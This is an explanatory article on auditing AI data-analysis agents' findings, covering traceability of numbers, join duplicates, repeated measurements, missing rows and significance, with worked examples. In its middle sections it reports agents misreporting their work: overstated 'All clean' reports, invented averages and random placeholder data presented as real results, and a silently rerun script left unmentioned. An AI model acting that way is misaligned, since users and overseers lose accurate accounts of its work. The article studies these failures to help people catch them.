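# Checking whether the findings of AI data-analysis agents are statistically valid

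## What data-analysis agents report and what makes a finding valid

A data-analysis agent is a language model that inspects a dataset, writes and runs code on it, and reports findings in prose. Its users ask questions in ordinary language and do not need to know statistics or programming. Anthropic (2026) reported in June that its model Claude answers 95% of the company's business analytics queries, with about 95% accuracy. In September OpenAI added a Data agent to its ChatGPT Work product, and the announcement, *Now everyone can put data to work* (2026), gives "Why did sales slow down?" as a typical question. Software that picks trends, differences and associations out of a table is older than language models (Law, Endert and Stasko, 2020, *Characterizing Automated Data Insights*). The newer agents also choose the analysis and explain to a manager what the result means.

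A finding, which many products call an insight, is a sentence that asserts something about the data or about the world the data describes. The following example, including its numbers, is invented. A manager at a company that sells software by subscription gives an agent the customer and support tables, asks whether there is anything worth knowing, and gets back a four-sentence report.

1. "Response times have climbed steadily for six months." (The monthly means are 100, 104, 98, 107, 103 and 110 minutes.)
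2. "Annual-plan customers spend significantly more (p = 0.034)."
3. "Five of the 20 attributes we examined are significantly linked to renewal."
4. "Onboarding training cuts churn from 26% to 14%." (Churn is the share of customers who leave.)

All four are fluent, specific and easy to act on, but whether the manager should act on them depends on how the agent reached them.

### From a table to a report

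The agent first lists the tables, reads the column names, looks at some rows and decides what each column means. It can make many mistakes at this stage, before it has calculated anything. "Response time" might mean the time until the first reply or until the problem is solved, and it might or might not include nights. Anthropic gives the example of "active users", where somebody has to decide which actions count as activity, whether to include fraudulent accounts, and how far back to look. *Neurodata Without Boredom* (2026) tested agents on neuroscience data, and one of its categories of failure is assuming what the data meant without checking the raw data or the documentation.

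An agent has to guess more when a request is vague. Requests range from precise questions about two named quantities to what *Open Tabular Insight Extraction* (Gomm, de Rijke and Hulsebos, 2026) calls a loosely directed need. OpenAI's internal agent, which ran on GPT-5.2 in January 2026, asks for clarification when a request is unclear (Xu, Suresh and Tang, 2026, *Inside OpenAI's in-house data agent*). If nobody replies, it falls back on defaults. For a question about business growth that gives no dates, it may use the last seven days or the last 30, and growth can easily be positive over one period and negative over the other.

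Next the agent chooses which rows to leave out, how to define the groups, which test to run and which other variables to hold constant. Often several choices are defensible and lead to different answers. In *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026), 150 copies of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, tested the same six hypotheses on the same stock-market data, and a single choice of method could account for nearly all the variation between their estimates. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) reports similar variation in effect sizes, p-values and conclusions on three other datasets. Discarding flawed analyses does not remove the variation. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026), reviewers with doctoral-level training examined analyses by agents with opposing personas and found some without major methodological errors on both sides of each question. So an agent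 can mislead without making a major error at this step, by presenting one defensible answer as the only one or by trying several analyses and reporting only the one with the most favorable result.

The agent then runs the code. A crash does little harm, since the agent sees it and tries again. Silent errors do more harm. Xu and colleagues name three common ones: many-to-many joins, misapplied filters, and unhandled missing values. Suppose one customer has three orders and two support tickets. Joining the two tables on the customer's name raises no error, but it produces six rows in which each order appears twice, so the customer's total spending doubles. *LongDS-Bench* (2026) warns in its grading instructions that a run marked as successful may still have got the meaning wrong.

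Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) measured the causes of such failures in *CODA-BENCH*. Their agents had to find the right files among an average of 980 and then compute an answer, and the researchers classified 200 failed runs by hand. For GPT-5.5, wrong analysis logic caused 44% of the failures, wrong files caused 33%, and crashes, timeouts and similar problems caused only 6.5%. The researchers add that once an agent has settled on the wrong file, no later work on the code can correct the result.

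Sources disagree about which early step is weakest. Anthropic blames most errors on matching the question to the right data, and calls the query trivial once that is done. *Can AI Agents Answer Your Data Questions?* (2026) reports that agents usually pick the right data and then fail to plan or implement the computation. Both are probably right about their own settings, because Anthropic's agent has to choose among potentially millions of fields. An experiment by Zhang and colleagues fits that reading. On their harder tasks, telling GPT-5.5 exactly which files to use raised its success rate from 44.5% to 68.9%, but nearly a third of its answers were still wrong.

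Last, the agent reads the output and writes prose. *NIBench* (Zhong, Xia and colleagues, 2026) isolates this step. In November it gave Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra the raw tables of a large Alzheimer's study and 36 claims from published papers, and asked whether the data supported each claim, contradicted it or left it undetermined. Each model went through all the claims three times. The code from all 18 runs regenerated the reported numbers, yet each model disagreed with the experts' conclusion in 29 of its 108 judgments (26.9%). All the disagreements were about whether the evidence was sufficient, and neither model called a supported claim contradicted or the reverse. Claude Opus 5.5 was too certain 18 times and too cautious 11 times, while GPT-6 Astra was too certain 7 times and too cautious 22 times. The experts' labels are themselves judgments, and all the data came from one much-studied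 group of patients, so the rate may not carry over to other kinds of data, such as sales tables. Still, the results show that an agent can report a reproducible number and draw a conclusion that the number doesn't support.

Peng and Zhao (2026) point out in *Self-service data analytics in Slack* that someone who asks an agent a question in a chat channel may get back one or two numbers, with no trend line or related metric to compare them with, and will probably accept a confident wrong answer. Anthropic acknowledges that it has no robust solution for wrong answers that look plausible and are used without anyone objecting.

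### Descriptive, inferential and causal claims

What a finding needs in order to be valid depends on how much it asserts.

A descriptive claim, such as "The mean response time in the sixth month was 110 minutes", is only about the recorded rows, so it needs no p-value. It is valid if the rows are the ones the claim describes, none is missing or counted twice, and the arithmetic is right.

An inferential claim is about the population or process that produced the rows. Sentences 2 and 3 of the made-up report are inferential because "significantly" means that the pattern is more than an accident of which customers were in the table. Such a claim needs everything a descriptive claim needs, plus a calculation of how far chance alone could have moved the numbers. That calculation depends on assumptions about how the rows were produced, most often that they are independent of each other. It must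 also account for how many other patterns the agent looked for.

A causal claim is about what would happen if someone changed something. "Cuts", in sentence 4, is a causal verb, and a manager who reads it will want to buy more training. To support the claim, the analyst needs a real association between training and churn, and a reason to believe that the customers being compared would have left at the same rate if training made no difference. Random assignment provides such a reason. Without it, the analyst has to deal with confounders, which are third factors that affect both the supposed cause and the outcome, and argue that no important ones remain.

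One sentence can contain more than one kind of finding. Peng and Zhao give this example of a good answer: sign-ups dropped 12% on a Tuesday, the payment service had an incident that morning, and the dip was concentrated in the affected region. The 12% drop is descriptive. Mentioning the incident suggests a cause, and the regional concentration is the only real evidence for it, because the other regions show what Tuesday looked like without the incident.

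Sentence 1 is harder to classify. It is descriptive if read as a summary of the six recorded means, but inferential if read as a warning that the support desk is getting slower. A manager who hires staff because of it is treating it as inferential. It is safest to check a finding as the strongest claim that its reader will act on.

*DAComp* (Lei, Meng and colleagues, 2025) sorted 100 open-ended business tasks by purpose and found that agents scored well on what had happened but much lower on why it had happened and what to do about it. The tested models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, now have successors, and the scores reward the general quality of a report as well as its truth. The result still matters because vendors now invite users to ask why something happened. The companies' own accuracy figures provide little reassurance about the answers, since Anthropic and Xu and colleagues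 both test their agents on questions with known answers. A high score on those tests is evidence about descriptive claims but provides almost none about significance or causes.

### The statistical terms, with one example

Suppose 20 customers each look at an old and a new page layout, and 15 prefer the new one.

The null hypothesis is the assumption that there is no effect. Here it means that each customer is equally likely to pick either layout, so the count behaves like the number of heads in 20 tosses of a fair coin.

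The p-value is the probability, if there were no effect and the test's assumptions held, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. Twenty tosses have 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 equally likely sequences, and 21,700 of them contain 15 or more heads, which is 2.07%. Fifteen or more votes for the old layout would have been just as extreme, so the probability doubles:

p = 2 × 21,700 / 1,048,576 ≈ 0.041

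By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant when p is below 0.05, so this one, at 0.041, just qualifies. But the calculation assumes that the customers chose independently, so the p-value is wrong if five of them were colleagues who had discussed the choice.

A false positive is a reported effect where there is none. With 20 customers choosing between two options, 15 votes for either one is the smallest majority that reaches significance. If nobody had a preference, 4.1% of such studies would still give a false positive.

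The effect size is how large the difference is, which is separate from how strong the evidence is that it isn't zero. Here 75% of customers preferred the new layout, compared with the 50% expected if there were no preference, so the effect size is 25 percentage points. If 1,050 of 2,000 customers had preferred it, the effect size would have been only 2.5 points, but the p-value would have been smaller, at about 0.027. The manager therefore can't tell from "significantly more" how large the difference is.

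A confidence interval gives the range of effect sizes compatible with the data. For 15 out of 20, the 95% interval for the true share runs from about 51% to 91%. The 95% means that, over many repeated studies, at least 95% of the intervals computed this way would contain the true share. This interval excludes 50%, which agrees with the p-value, but the preference could be anywhere from almost none to very strong.

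Statistical power is the probability that a test gives a significant result when an effect of a given size exists. If 75% of all customers prefer the new layout, a study of 20 customers will detect that preference 62% of the time. If 60% prefer it, the study will detect the preference 13% of the time. A finding of "no significant difference" from a study that small is therefore hardly evidence that there is no difference.

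Power also explains why a p-value is not the probability that a finding is false, which is the most common way to misread it. If 10 of 100 such studies test layouts that 75% of customers really prefer, and the other 90 test layouts that make no difference, p falls below 0.05 in an average of 6.2 of the 10 and 3.7 of the 90. Nearly four in ten of these "significant" results are therefore false.

Agents compute these quantities reliably but can still misread them. Zhong and colleagues' study included the claim that people with two early biological signs of Alzheimer's progress to dementia faster than people with neither. GPT-6 Astra estimated that their rate was 45 times as high, with a 95% interval from 8.9 to 229.5, and called the claim undetermined because so few people had progressed. The interval is very wide, but the claim was only about direction, and the whole interval lies above 1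 (equal rates). The experts' answer was "supported". For another claim, that two yearly rates of change rise together, Claude Opus 5.5 obtained a coefficient of 0.189 with an interval from −0.009 to 0.367. Claude answered "supported" even though that interval includes zero, while the experts' answer was "undetermined".

### The order of the checks

Someone who has to accept or reject the four sentences can take each through five checks.

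1. The numbers exist. Every figure in the sentence comes from code that ran, and the execution log, the record of the code and what it returned, shows where.
2. The rows are sound. Each row stands for what the analysis supposes, counts once, and has no missing companions that would change the answer.
3. The test fits. Its assumptions match the way the data arose, and it addresses the claim in the sentence.
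4. All tests are counted, including those that the agent ran and left out of the report.
5. The causal wording is earned.

The order matters because each check assumes the result of the previous one is correct. Suppose a faulty join had entered each of the 20 customers twice. The table would show 30 preferences out of 40, and the same test would return p = 0.002 instead of 0.041, even though the data contained no new information. Choosing the test more carefully would not fix this. Similarly, a correction for the number of tests can't fix wrong p-values, because it takes them as input, and there is little point in debating what caused an association that may be due to chance.

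Doing the checks in this order also saves time, because looking up a number in the log takes minutes, while settling a cause may take an experiment lasting months. A purely descriptive claim needs only the first two checks, and an inferential one needs the first four. Sentence 4 needs all five, and it is also the one where people are tempted to start with the last check, by arguing about which customers sign up for training before anyone has looked for the 26% in the log.

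## Tracing each reported number to code that ran

The first check uses the agent's report, its execution log and the original data files, and requires no statistics. A manager who has only the report should ask for the log and the script before relying on any reported number.

### Splitting the report into claims

One sentence often contains several claims, and each can be wrong separately. "Onboarding training cuts churn from 26% to 14%" contains three: 26% of customers without training left, 14% of those with training left, and the training caused the difference. The two percentages should appear in the log. The log can't establish that the training caused the difference, so that claim has to be tested in the causal check.

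For each number, the reader writes down the column it came from, the filter that selected the rows, the denominator, and the line of output that contains the result. For the churn sentence, the record might look like this (the entries are invented, like the report):

| Number | Column | Filter | Denominator | Line of output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26% | `churned` | `training = no` | 500 customers | `no: 130 / 500 = 0.26` |
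| 14% | `churned` | `training = yes` | 500 customers | `yes: 70 / 500 = 0.14` |

The denominator gets its own column because the sentence omits it, and 14% could equally be 7 customers out of 50.

Some findings imply numbers without stating them. "Significantly more" in sentence 2 implies two average spending amounts, and the reader should find both in the log beside the p-value of 0.034. "Five of the 20 attributes" in sentence 3 implies at least 20 test results.

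Statements about the work itself, such as "we removed duplicates", need a source too. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, examined 435 reports that agents had written for software developers and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 of them (37%). They also classified 339 claims that agents had taken back after users challenged them, of which only 11 misreported a quantity and 235 overstated what the work had achieved. In one case an agent announced "All clean" after filtering a code checker's output down to the number of files checked, which showed only that the check had run.

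The reader then loads the original files in a new session, which holds no leftover variables, reruns the agent's script from top to bottom, and compares the output with the record. This exposes code that never ran, code that depends on a step the agent later deleted, and a script that differs from the one behind the report. The data must be the same snapshot, because a live customer table may give a different churn rate a week later. Any random step, such as drawing a sample, must use the same seed, the starting value that determines the random numbers.

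The reader then marks every number that still has no source. A marked number may still be correct, since the agent may have calculated it without saving the result or quoted it from a document. But nobody should base a decision on it until someone has computed it from the data.

### How wrong numbers get into the prose

Code computes the numbers, but the language model writes the summary word by word, so figures in the summary can differ from those in the code's output. KDnuggets' *I Asked ChatGPT to Analyze 3 Datasets*, a 2026 test of GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.6 Luna on three small files, contains several examples.

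Terra analyzed a file of 40 orders and warned that only 22 of 50 had delivery dates, with 28 still pending. The 22 was right, but no code in the session had produced the 50 or the 28, and the true number pending was 18. Because 22 and 28 add up to 50, checking the arithmetic would not reveal the error.

In a run on regional sales, the model printed code without executing it and wrote results underneath. It gave Asia-Pacific sales as $3.68 million, or 32% of the total. The file's figure is 3,675.49, with no unit, and the share is 30.4%. An agent that executes its code can still report wrong numbers. Luna ran its queries and correctly put Asia-Pacific about 32% ahead of northern Europe, but it also put the region more than 60% above two US regions combined, when the real gap was 2.8%.

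An invented number can also be nearly right. *From FAIR to AWARE* (2026), a paper on earth-science agents, describes an answer that placed an inland city about 392 kilometres from the nearest coast. That distance was not in the supplied data. The model had generated it from what it learned in training, and it looked just like the computed figures around it.

Long runs make tracing harder because an agent may summarize a result, store the summary and pass it to another agent before anyone writes the report. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) calls reliable tracing of individual claims through such runs an open problem.

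### Matching the number to the right line

A reported number can be unsupported even if it appears in the log. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) hand-labelled 256 numbers in papers written by AI research agents and judged 53 of them to be unsupported results. Of those 53, 47 were in the agents' files but belonged to a different experiment, measure or model. For example, one paper presented a standard deviation from another run as a method's error, and a "multiplier" of 1.57 matched only a timing of 1.57 seconds. Searching for the value alone accepted 87–95% of the unsupported numbers.

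Their automatic checker also compares the words around a number in the paper with the labels around the matching entry in the result files, then repeats the search with up to ten slightly altered values (for 0.4583, values from 0.4573 to 0.4593). It accepts the number only if the labels overlap enough and the original value fits better than every altered one. Human annotators agreed with 78 of its 85 acceptances. But it accepted only about a quarter of the numbers in the papers, and most of the rest were also traceable, so a failed match is a reason to look further, not proof of an error. These proportions come from scientific papers and may differ for business reports. A reader can apply the same test by eye, by checking that the label on the output line names the measure, group and period in the claim.

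Each number also has to be traced back to the data file, because an agent can type invented inputs into code that runs without errors. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes an agent running on MiniMax-M3 that was pooling the results of published studies and couldn't read the tables in one source. It made up averages in its script and reported a pooled effect with p = 0.047. In *From FAIR to AWARE*, agents whose download had failed filled variables with random numbers and gave the variables names that suggested real model output. A clean rerun reproduces typed-in values exactly, so the check also needs to include reading the script for constants and random-number generators.

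Better software could prevent much of this. Alfaqeeh and colleagues recommend inserting values into the report directly from the result files, so the model never retypes them. *Autonomous LLM-driven research from data to human-verifiable research papers* (Ifargan, Hafner and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that links each number in a paper to its formula, then to a table, an output file and the lines of code that produced it. But about 10–20% of the papers this system wrote on simple tasks contained fundamental errors. The links make such errors easier to find, but they don't stop the agent from running the wrong analysis.

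### When the text matches the log and the code is wrong

Wu, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Performance, Failures, and Oversight of a Large Language Model Agent*, tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 between February and July 2026. They used records of patients treated for an eye disease and had a published analysis of them for comparison. They tested three ways of using Claude at three levels of instruction, and ran each combination three times. Claude only proposed research questions in nine of the 27 runs, wrote and carried out an analysis plan in another nine, and carried out the researchers' plan in the last nine. One of the 18 analysis runs failed, which left 17 narrative summaries. Eight were fully satisfactory, seven had minor issues, and two contained clinically meaningful errors.

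In one of those two, Claude reported that a drug significantly affected how soon patients reached good vision, and concluded that the drug was superior. The published analysis had found no such effect. In the other, Claude reported that patients who started with better vision kept good vision for a shorter time. The opposite is true. Claude called the result paradoxical and offered an explanation, when it should have suspected an error in the code.

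Invented numbers were rare. The researchers compared the result texts with the logs line by line, and the figures matched in nearly all runs. Most of the mistakes were in the code:

- **Wrong rows.** In six of the nine runs where Claude wrote its own plan, it used "greater than" where the reference analysis used "greater than or equal to", or the equivalent, and so lost 184 of 5,978 eyes.
- **Wrong variables.** The supplied plan told Claude to leave the number of injections out of the model and explained why. Claude repeatedly put it in. In one run this lowered a hazard ratio, the factor by which the rate of reaching an outcome changes, from 1.434 to 1.219.
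- **Wrong units.** Some runs gave the hazard ratio for each additional letter read on an eye chart, 1.075, although eye specialists use steps of five letters. The two agree, since 1.075⁵ ≈ 1.44, but a reader who expects the usual unit would think the effect much smaller than it is.

When one script crashed, Claude corrected it, reran it and summarized the new results without mentioning the change. A clean rerun of the original script would have revealed this immediately.

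A good plan did not predict correct code. The two best plans led to the worst results. One treated vision as a continuous measure, but the script split it into categories and crashed. The other excluded the number of injections, but the script included it. The least specific plan produced the right set of patients. Wu and colleagues suggest that language models generate text and code by somewhat separate processes, and that they follow instructions to include something more reliably than instructions to leave it out. They also mention limits on how much text a model can take into account. Nine plans are too few to settle the cause. Because the code need not follow the plan, the reader has to check the filters and the model formula in the code itself.

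### Auditing the computation and its description

Dutta and Moharir (2026), in *Trace Integrity for LLM Data Agents*, set out what such a check should cover. By a trace they mean the record of the computation behind an answer, and they require seven properties of it:

| Property | What the reviewer checks |
|---|---|
| Explicit | The trace records the measure, grouping, filters, joins and time window |
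| Executable | It contains a query or program that runs |
| Schema-valid | Every table and column it uses exists |
| Operator-faithful | The operations match the request, such as an average where the user asked for an average |
| Replayable | The same data give the same result again |
| Answer-consistent | The prose follows from the result |
| Auditable | A reviewer can inspect the computation and its assumptions |

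They also propose that the agent write an "execution contract" before it queries the data, naming the tables, join key, filters, grouping, numerator and denominator. Software can then compare the query with the contract and block a mismatch before the user sees an answer. The agent should normally commit to the contract before it sees any values, because afterwards it can plausibly explain a computation it never intended.

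A wrong computation can produce a right answer. If an agent forgets to exclude trial accounts from a revenue total, the total is still correct in a quarter when trial accounts paid nothing, but wrong once some of them pay. To measure how often this happens, Dutta and Moharir gave Claude Haiku 4.5 100 database questions under three prompting methods. It produced 66 correct answers in all, but the traces for 35 of those failed the audit. These results don't establish how often right answers come from wrong computations, because the checker sometimes rejects a query that is merely written differently from the reference, and the reference queries are themselves unreliable. *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (2026) found errors in 52.8% of the examples in the same question set.

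*AIRepr* (Zeng, Jin and colleagues, 2025) tests the written description of an analysis instead. An analyst model solves a task and writes down its steps. An inspector model receives those steps and minimal context, such as the file locations, and writes its own code. The analysis counts as reproducible if both programs lead to the same result. The study used 1,032 tasks and five models, including GPT-4o and o3-mini, all of which now have successors. Of the reproducible analyses, 64.4% were correct, compared with 53.5% of the other analyses whose code ran. Part of that gap may exist because easy tasks are easier both to describe and to solve. More than a third of the reproducible analyses were still wrong, because the inspector can follow a clear description of a bad method and reach the same wrong result.

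The test can catch the kind of mismatch that Wu and colleagues found. An inspector who followed the plan would leave out the number of injections and get a different hazard ratio from the analyst's. A manager can run a similar test by giving a colleague or a fresh session the data and the agent's description of its method, but not the code or the results, and asking for the churn rate in each group.

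### Traceable numbers that answer the wrong question

In the KDnuggets test, the user asked for the average delivery time in the file of 40 orders. Terra subtracted the shipping date from the delivery date and answered 2.6 days. Customers waited an average of 6.09 days from order to delivery. The 2.6 came from valid code that ran, and a clean rerun reproduces it. "Delivery time" can also mean time in transit, which 2.6 measures correctly, so the answer is wrong only because of the question's purpose.

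Listing the columns lets a reader catch this error by seeing `delivered_date - shipped_date` beside a question about how long customers wait. No test of the code would catch it, and the figure passed the model's own review. It helps to write down which columns and rows should be used to answer the question before opening the agent's report.

Valid code also lay behind KDnuggets' cases of duplicate rows, missing heights and a misleading shipping trend, which need checks of their own.

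The churn sentence could be wrong in the same way as the delivery time. If `training = yes` means a customer was invited, and many of those invited never attended, then 14% is the churn rate of invited customers and the sentence misdescribes it. The reader can't learn this from the log and has to consult the table's documentation or ask the person who maintains it.

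## Checking the rows behind a finding: duplicates, repeated measurements and missing records

Code that runs on the right columns can still produce a wrong number if the table has too many or too few rows. The second check is mostly counting, and it uses the data files and the script.

### What one row stands for

The grain of a table is what each row represents, such as one order, or one customer in one month. The reader should write the grain down as a sentence ("one row per customer") before looking at any results. The columns that identify a row at that grain are the table's key. If the sentence is true, the table has as many distinct key values as rows.

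Column names rarely show a table's grain, which is what each row represents. *Grain Theory* (Karayannidis, 2026) treats the grain as a declaration about meaning that someone has to make from knowledge of the business. A table with an order number, a date and an amount might hold one row per order, or one row for each version of an order that a customer changed. Adding up the amounts gives the revenue only in the first case.

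The regional sales file in KDnuggets' test, for example, should have one row per region and year, but six region-year pairs among its 59 rows have more than one. Three of the extra rows are exact copies, all from the western US. Four pairs have conflicting figures. Asia-Pacific sales for 2015 appear as both 173.46 and 126.78, and the western US has four rows for 2012 with three different values.

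What to do about a repeated key depends on why it repeats.

| Rows with the same key | How to recognize them | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Exact duplicates | Every column matches | Keep one, if the event happened only once |
| Conflicting duplicates | The key matches but other values differ | Ask the table's owner which is right, or report the result under each |
| Rows multiplied by a join | The key was unique before the join | Correct the join and rerun it |
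| Legitimate repeats | The rows describe separate real events | Keep them all, and allow for their similarity in any test |

A blanket command such as `drop_duplicates()` in pandas, Python's main library for tables, can't make these distinctions. By default it removes any row that matches an earlier one in every column. If a table records only the customer, date and amount, and someone bought the same $20 item twice in one day, the command deletes a real sale. An agent can also set it to compare only the region and year. It then keeps the first row for each region and year, so the Asia-Pacific figure for 2015 depends on the order of the rows in the file.

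Each row in KDnuggets' Olympic file records one athlete in one event, so an athlete can properly appear more than once, and 11 do. Cutting the 352 rows to one for each of the 336 athletes could discard real results. It is better to keep the rows and count either entries or athletes, depending on the question. Of the 352 entries, 120 (34.1%) won a medal, while 35.4% of the athletes won at least one.

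A row can have a unique key and still not be real. One of the sample rows that KDnuggets prints, for a Canadian bronze medalist named John Testman with the ID 999998, looks like a leftover test entry.

### Joins that multiply or lose rows

Karayannidis describes a join error that is harder to spot than the earlier example of orders doubled by support tickets. One table holds revenue for each customer, channel and date, and another holds units sold for each customer, product and date. A report needs both figures per customer and date, so the obvious query joins the tables on those two columns and sums revenue and units.

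Suppose a customer buys three products through two channels in one day. The join pairs every channel row with every product row, which makes six rows. Each revenue figure appears three times and each unit count twice, so revenue triples and units double. The final table still has one row per customer and date, as the report requires. A test on a small sample would probably miss the error, because the answer is correct whenever a customer uses one channel and buys one product. Database designers call this a fan trap, and they call the opposite error, in which a join loses rows, a chasm trap.

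The usual remedy for rows duplicated by a join is to aggregate each table to the level of detail the answer needs before joining. *Aggregation Consistency Errors in Semantic Layers and How to Avoid Them* (2023) warns that this can go wrong over a long chain of joins, because an average of averages can differ from the overall average. Carrying sums and counts through the chain and dividing at the end avoids that problem. The paper instead proposes weighting the copies so that each original row counts once. It also shows how a join can change the make-up of the data. In its example, a table holds one man and one woman, but after a join with two other tables, the woman has six times as many rows as the man.

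The reader can check a join by comparing the number of rows, the number of distinct keys and the total of an important column before and after it. If each order should match exactly one customer, the number of rows must not change. An increase means some customers appear more than once in the customer table, and a decrease means some orders had no match. The row count alone isn't enough, because gains and losses can cancel out. In pandas, `validate="many_to_one"` makes the join fail with an error if a key that should be unique repeats.

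Yan, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Fail Loudly*, built checks of this kind into the software that runs an agent's queries. In one example, an agent had to put two top-five rankings side by side, but joined them without specifying which rows belonged together and got 25 rows. The software rejects such a join until the agent names the matching column or says it wants every combination. In another example, a join silently dropped one year of data.

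The researchers compared their system with an existing agent, DS-STAR, on 1,054 tasks, using the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash for both. DS-STAR made silent errors, meaning wrong results that looked normal, on 405 tasks, and the new system made them on 289. With its checks switched off, the new system made 377, so the checks prevented roughly 88 silent errors. Errors in transforming data fell from 12.4% of delivered answers under DS-STAR to 3.7% under the new system, while errors in selecting data fell only from 17.6% to 15.6%. The smaller drop makes sense because software can't easily tell that the agent picked the wrong year, whereas it can detect a missing join column.

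### How duplicates create significance

Sentence 2 of the made-up report reads, "Annual-plan customers spend significantly more (p = 0.034)." Suppose the log shows a t-test, the standard test for a difference between two averages, on 200 rows. The comparison covers only 100 customers, 50 on annual plans and 50 on monthly plans. The agent joined them to a support table that lists two contacts for each customer, so each customer appears twice.

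Among the 100 real customers, annual customers spend an average of $560 and monthly customers $500, with a standard deviation of $200 in each group. The test divides the $60 difference by its standard error, which is how far the difference would typically move by chance from one sample to another:

standard error = 200 × √(1/50 + 1/50) = 40

t = 60 / 40 = 1.5, which gives p ≈ 0.14

Recording everyone twice leaves both averages where they were and barely changes the standard deviations. But the formula now divides by 100 customers per group instead of 50, so the standard error shrinks to about $28:

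t = 1.5 × √(198/98) ≈ 2.13, which gives p = 0.034

The 198 and 98 are the degrees of freedom, which in this test are the number of rows minus two. The log normally prints either these or the row counts, so a reader who knows there are 100 customers can quickly see that 198 is too high.

The manager should therefore reject the word "significantly". With the correct rows, the 95% interval for the difference runs from −$19 to $139, so annual customers might spend much more, or slightly less. With the duplicates, it runs from about $5 to $115 and wrongly excludes zero. If the two plans made no difference to spending, a test on doubled rows would give a significant result about 17% of the time instead of 5%.

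Uneven duplication changes the averages too. Suppose the join had repeated only ten annual customers, who spend an average of $800. The annual average would rise from $560 to $600, and the gap between the plans from $60 to $100. This is a realistic risk because a company's largest customers tend to have the most contacts, orders and tickets, so a join repeats their rows most often.

In KDnuggets' sales file, the three duplicate rows inflate the western US total by 30.3% and may also change which region ranks first. KDnuggets divides each region's sales by its years of data, which puts the western US ahead of Asia-Pacific by 290.9 to 245.0. The Asia-Pacific figure comes from the uncleaned total. If the western US figure does too, removing the duplicates lowers it to about 223, and Asia-Pacific ranks first even if either of its two conflicting figures for 2015 is removed.

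### Several real measurements of the same customer

Legitimate repeats can create false significance in the same way. Ten orders from one customer are real events, but they resemble each other because the same person with the same budget placed them, so they carry less information about customers in general than ten orders from ten people. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) gives the example of one participant who reads 40 sentences and produces 40 related observations. Treating related observations as if each came from a separate participant is called pseudoreplication.

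The design effect measures how much information the similarity costs:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

effective sample size = number of rows / design effect

Here m is the number of rows per customer, and ρ (rho) is the within-group correlation, which is 0 if two orders from the same customer are no more alike than orders from different customers, and 1 if orders from the same customer are identical.

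The formula comes from the variance of an average. If each order amount has variance σ² and the orders are independent, the average of m orders has variance σ²/m. If each pair of orders has correlation ρ, that variance is multiplied by the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, because each order shares variation with the m − 1 others.

With 10 orders from each of 100 customers and a correlation of 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7, so the 1,000 rows hold about as much information as 1,000 / 3.7 ≈ 270 independent ones. Ignoring this makes t too large by a factor of √3.7, or about 1.9, and gives a false positive about 31% of the time when no difference exists. Collecting more orders from the same customers helps little, because 100 customers with this correlation can't provide more information than 100 / 0.3 ≈ 333 independent orders, however many they place. Doubled records are the extreme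 case, with two rows per record and a correlation of 1, so 200 rows hold only as much information as 100.

This calculation applies when each customer belongs to only one of the groups being compared. If the claim is that the same customers spent more after a redesign, the test should use each customer's change in spending. The similarity between a customer's orders then makes the result more precise. The formula also assumes that each customer placed the same number of orders. If a few customers placed most of the orders, the effective sample is usually smaller than the formula gives.

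The simplest remedy is aggregation, in which the agent computes one average per customer and runs the ordinary test on those 100 values. This slightly changes the question, from the average order to the average customer, because a customer with one order now counts as much as a customer with 40. The two results may differ.

Cluster-robust standard errors keep all 1,000 rows and the original estimate, and change only its uncertainty. The ordinary formula treats each order's deviation from its expected value as independent. The cluster-robust formula adds up the deviations for each customer before squaring the totals. Unrelated deviations mostly cancel in these sums, but if a customer always spends more than expected, they accumulate and the standard error grows. In Python's statsmodels library, the setting is `cov_type="cluster"`, and the grouping column should be the customer. With a few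 dozen customers or fewer, these standard errors tend to be too small, and aggregation is safer.

Neither remedy requires knowing ρ, but the agent has to choose the right group. If several of the customers work for one company that sets their budget, the company is the group.

### Rows that disappear

KDnuggets also asked whether height helps an athlete win a medal. The model found that medalists averaged 176.5 cm and other athletes 176.2 cm, and concluded that height barely matters. But 226 of the 352 rows have no height, and pandas leaves blanks out of an average without a warning, so the comparison used only 126 rows.

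If values are missing at random, dropping the rows without them makes the result less precise but doesn't bias it. The reader can test whether they are by comparing the outcome in rows with and without the value. In the athlete data, whether a height was recorded predicts medals far better than the height itself does. Athletes with a recorded height won a medal 54% of the time, and those without one 23% of the time (p = 9 × 10⁻⁹).

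Much of that gap comes from differences between earlier and later rows. All 50 rows from 2016 onward have a height, and 80% of them have a medal. Of the 302 earlier rows, only 76 have a height and 26.5% have a medal. These figures imply that before 2016 about 37% of the athletes with a recorded height won a medal, compared with 23% of those without one. Separating the periods therefore shrinks the gap from 31 percentage points to 14, so even the earlier athletes among the 126 rows are an unusual selection. KDnuggets concludes that the file can't answer the question. Restricting the analysis to the years with complete heights wouldn't help, because only ten of those 50 rows are for athletes who didn't win a medal.

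A blank cell can also carry information. In the medal column, it means that the athlete won no medal, so dropping those rows would leave only medal winners. In the delivery-date column of the orders file, it means that the parcel hasn't arrived yet, which matters most when analyzing trends.

Some missing values are recorded as codes instead of being left blank. People may type −1 or 9999 for "unknown", and an average then includes those numbers as if they were real amounts. They may also use an ordinary-looking category code that the documentation never explains. Listing each column's most common values, minimum and maximum reveals many of these codes.

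Filters can also lose rows. Yan and colleagues give the example of a filter for "United States" in a column that contains "USA". Their software rejects the filter only if it has already listed every value in the column, since a value missing from a preview may appear further down. *Neurodata Without Boredom* found that agents made inconsistent or unjustified choices about which trials and recording sessions to exclude.

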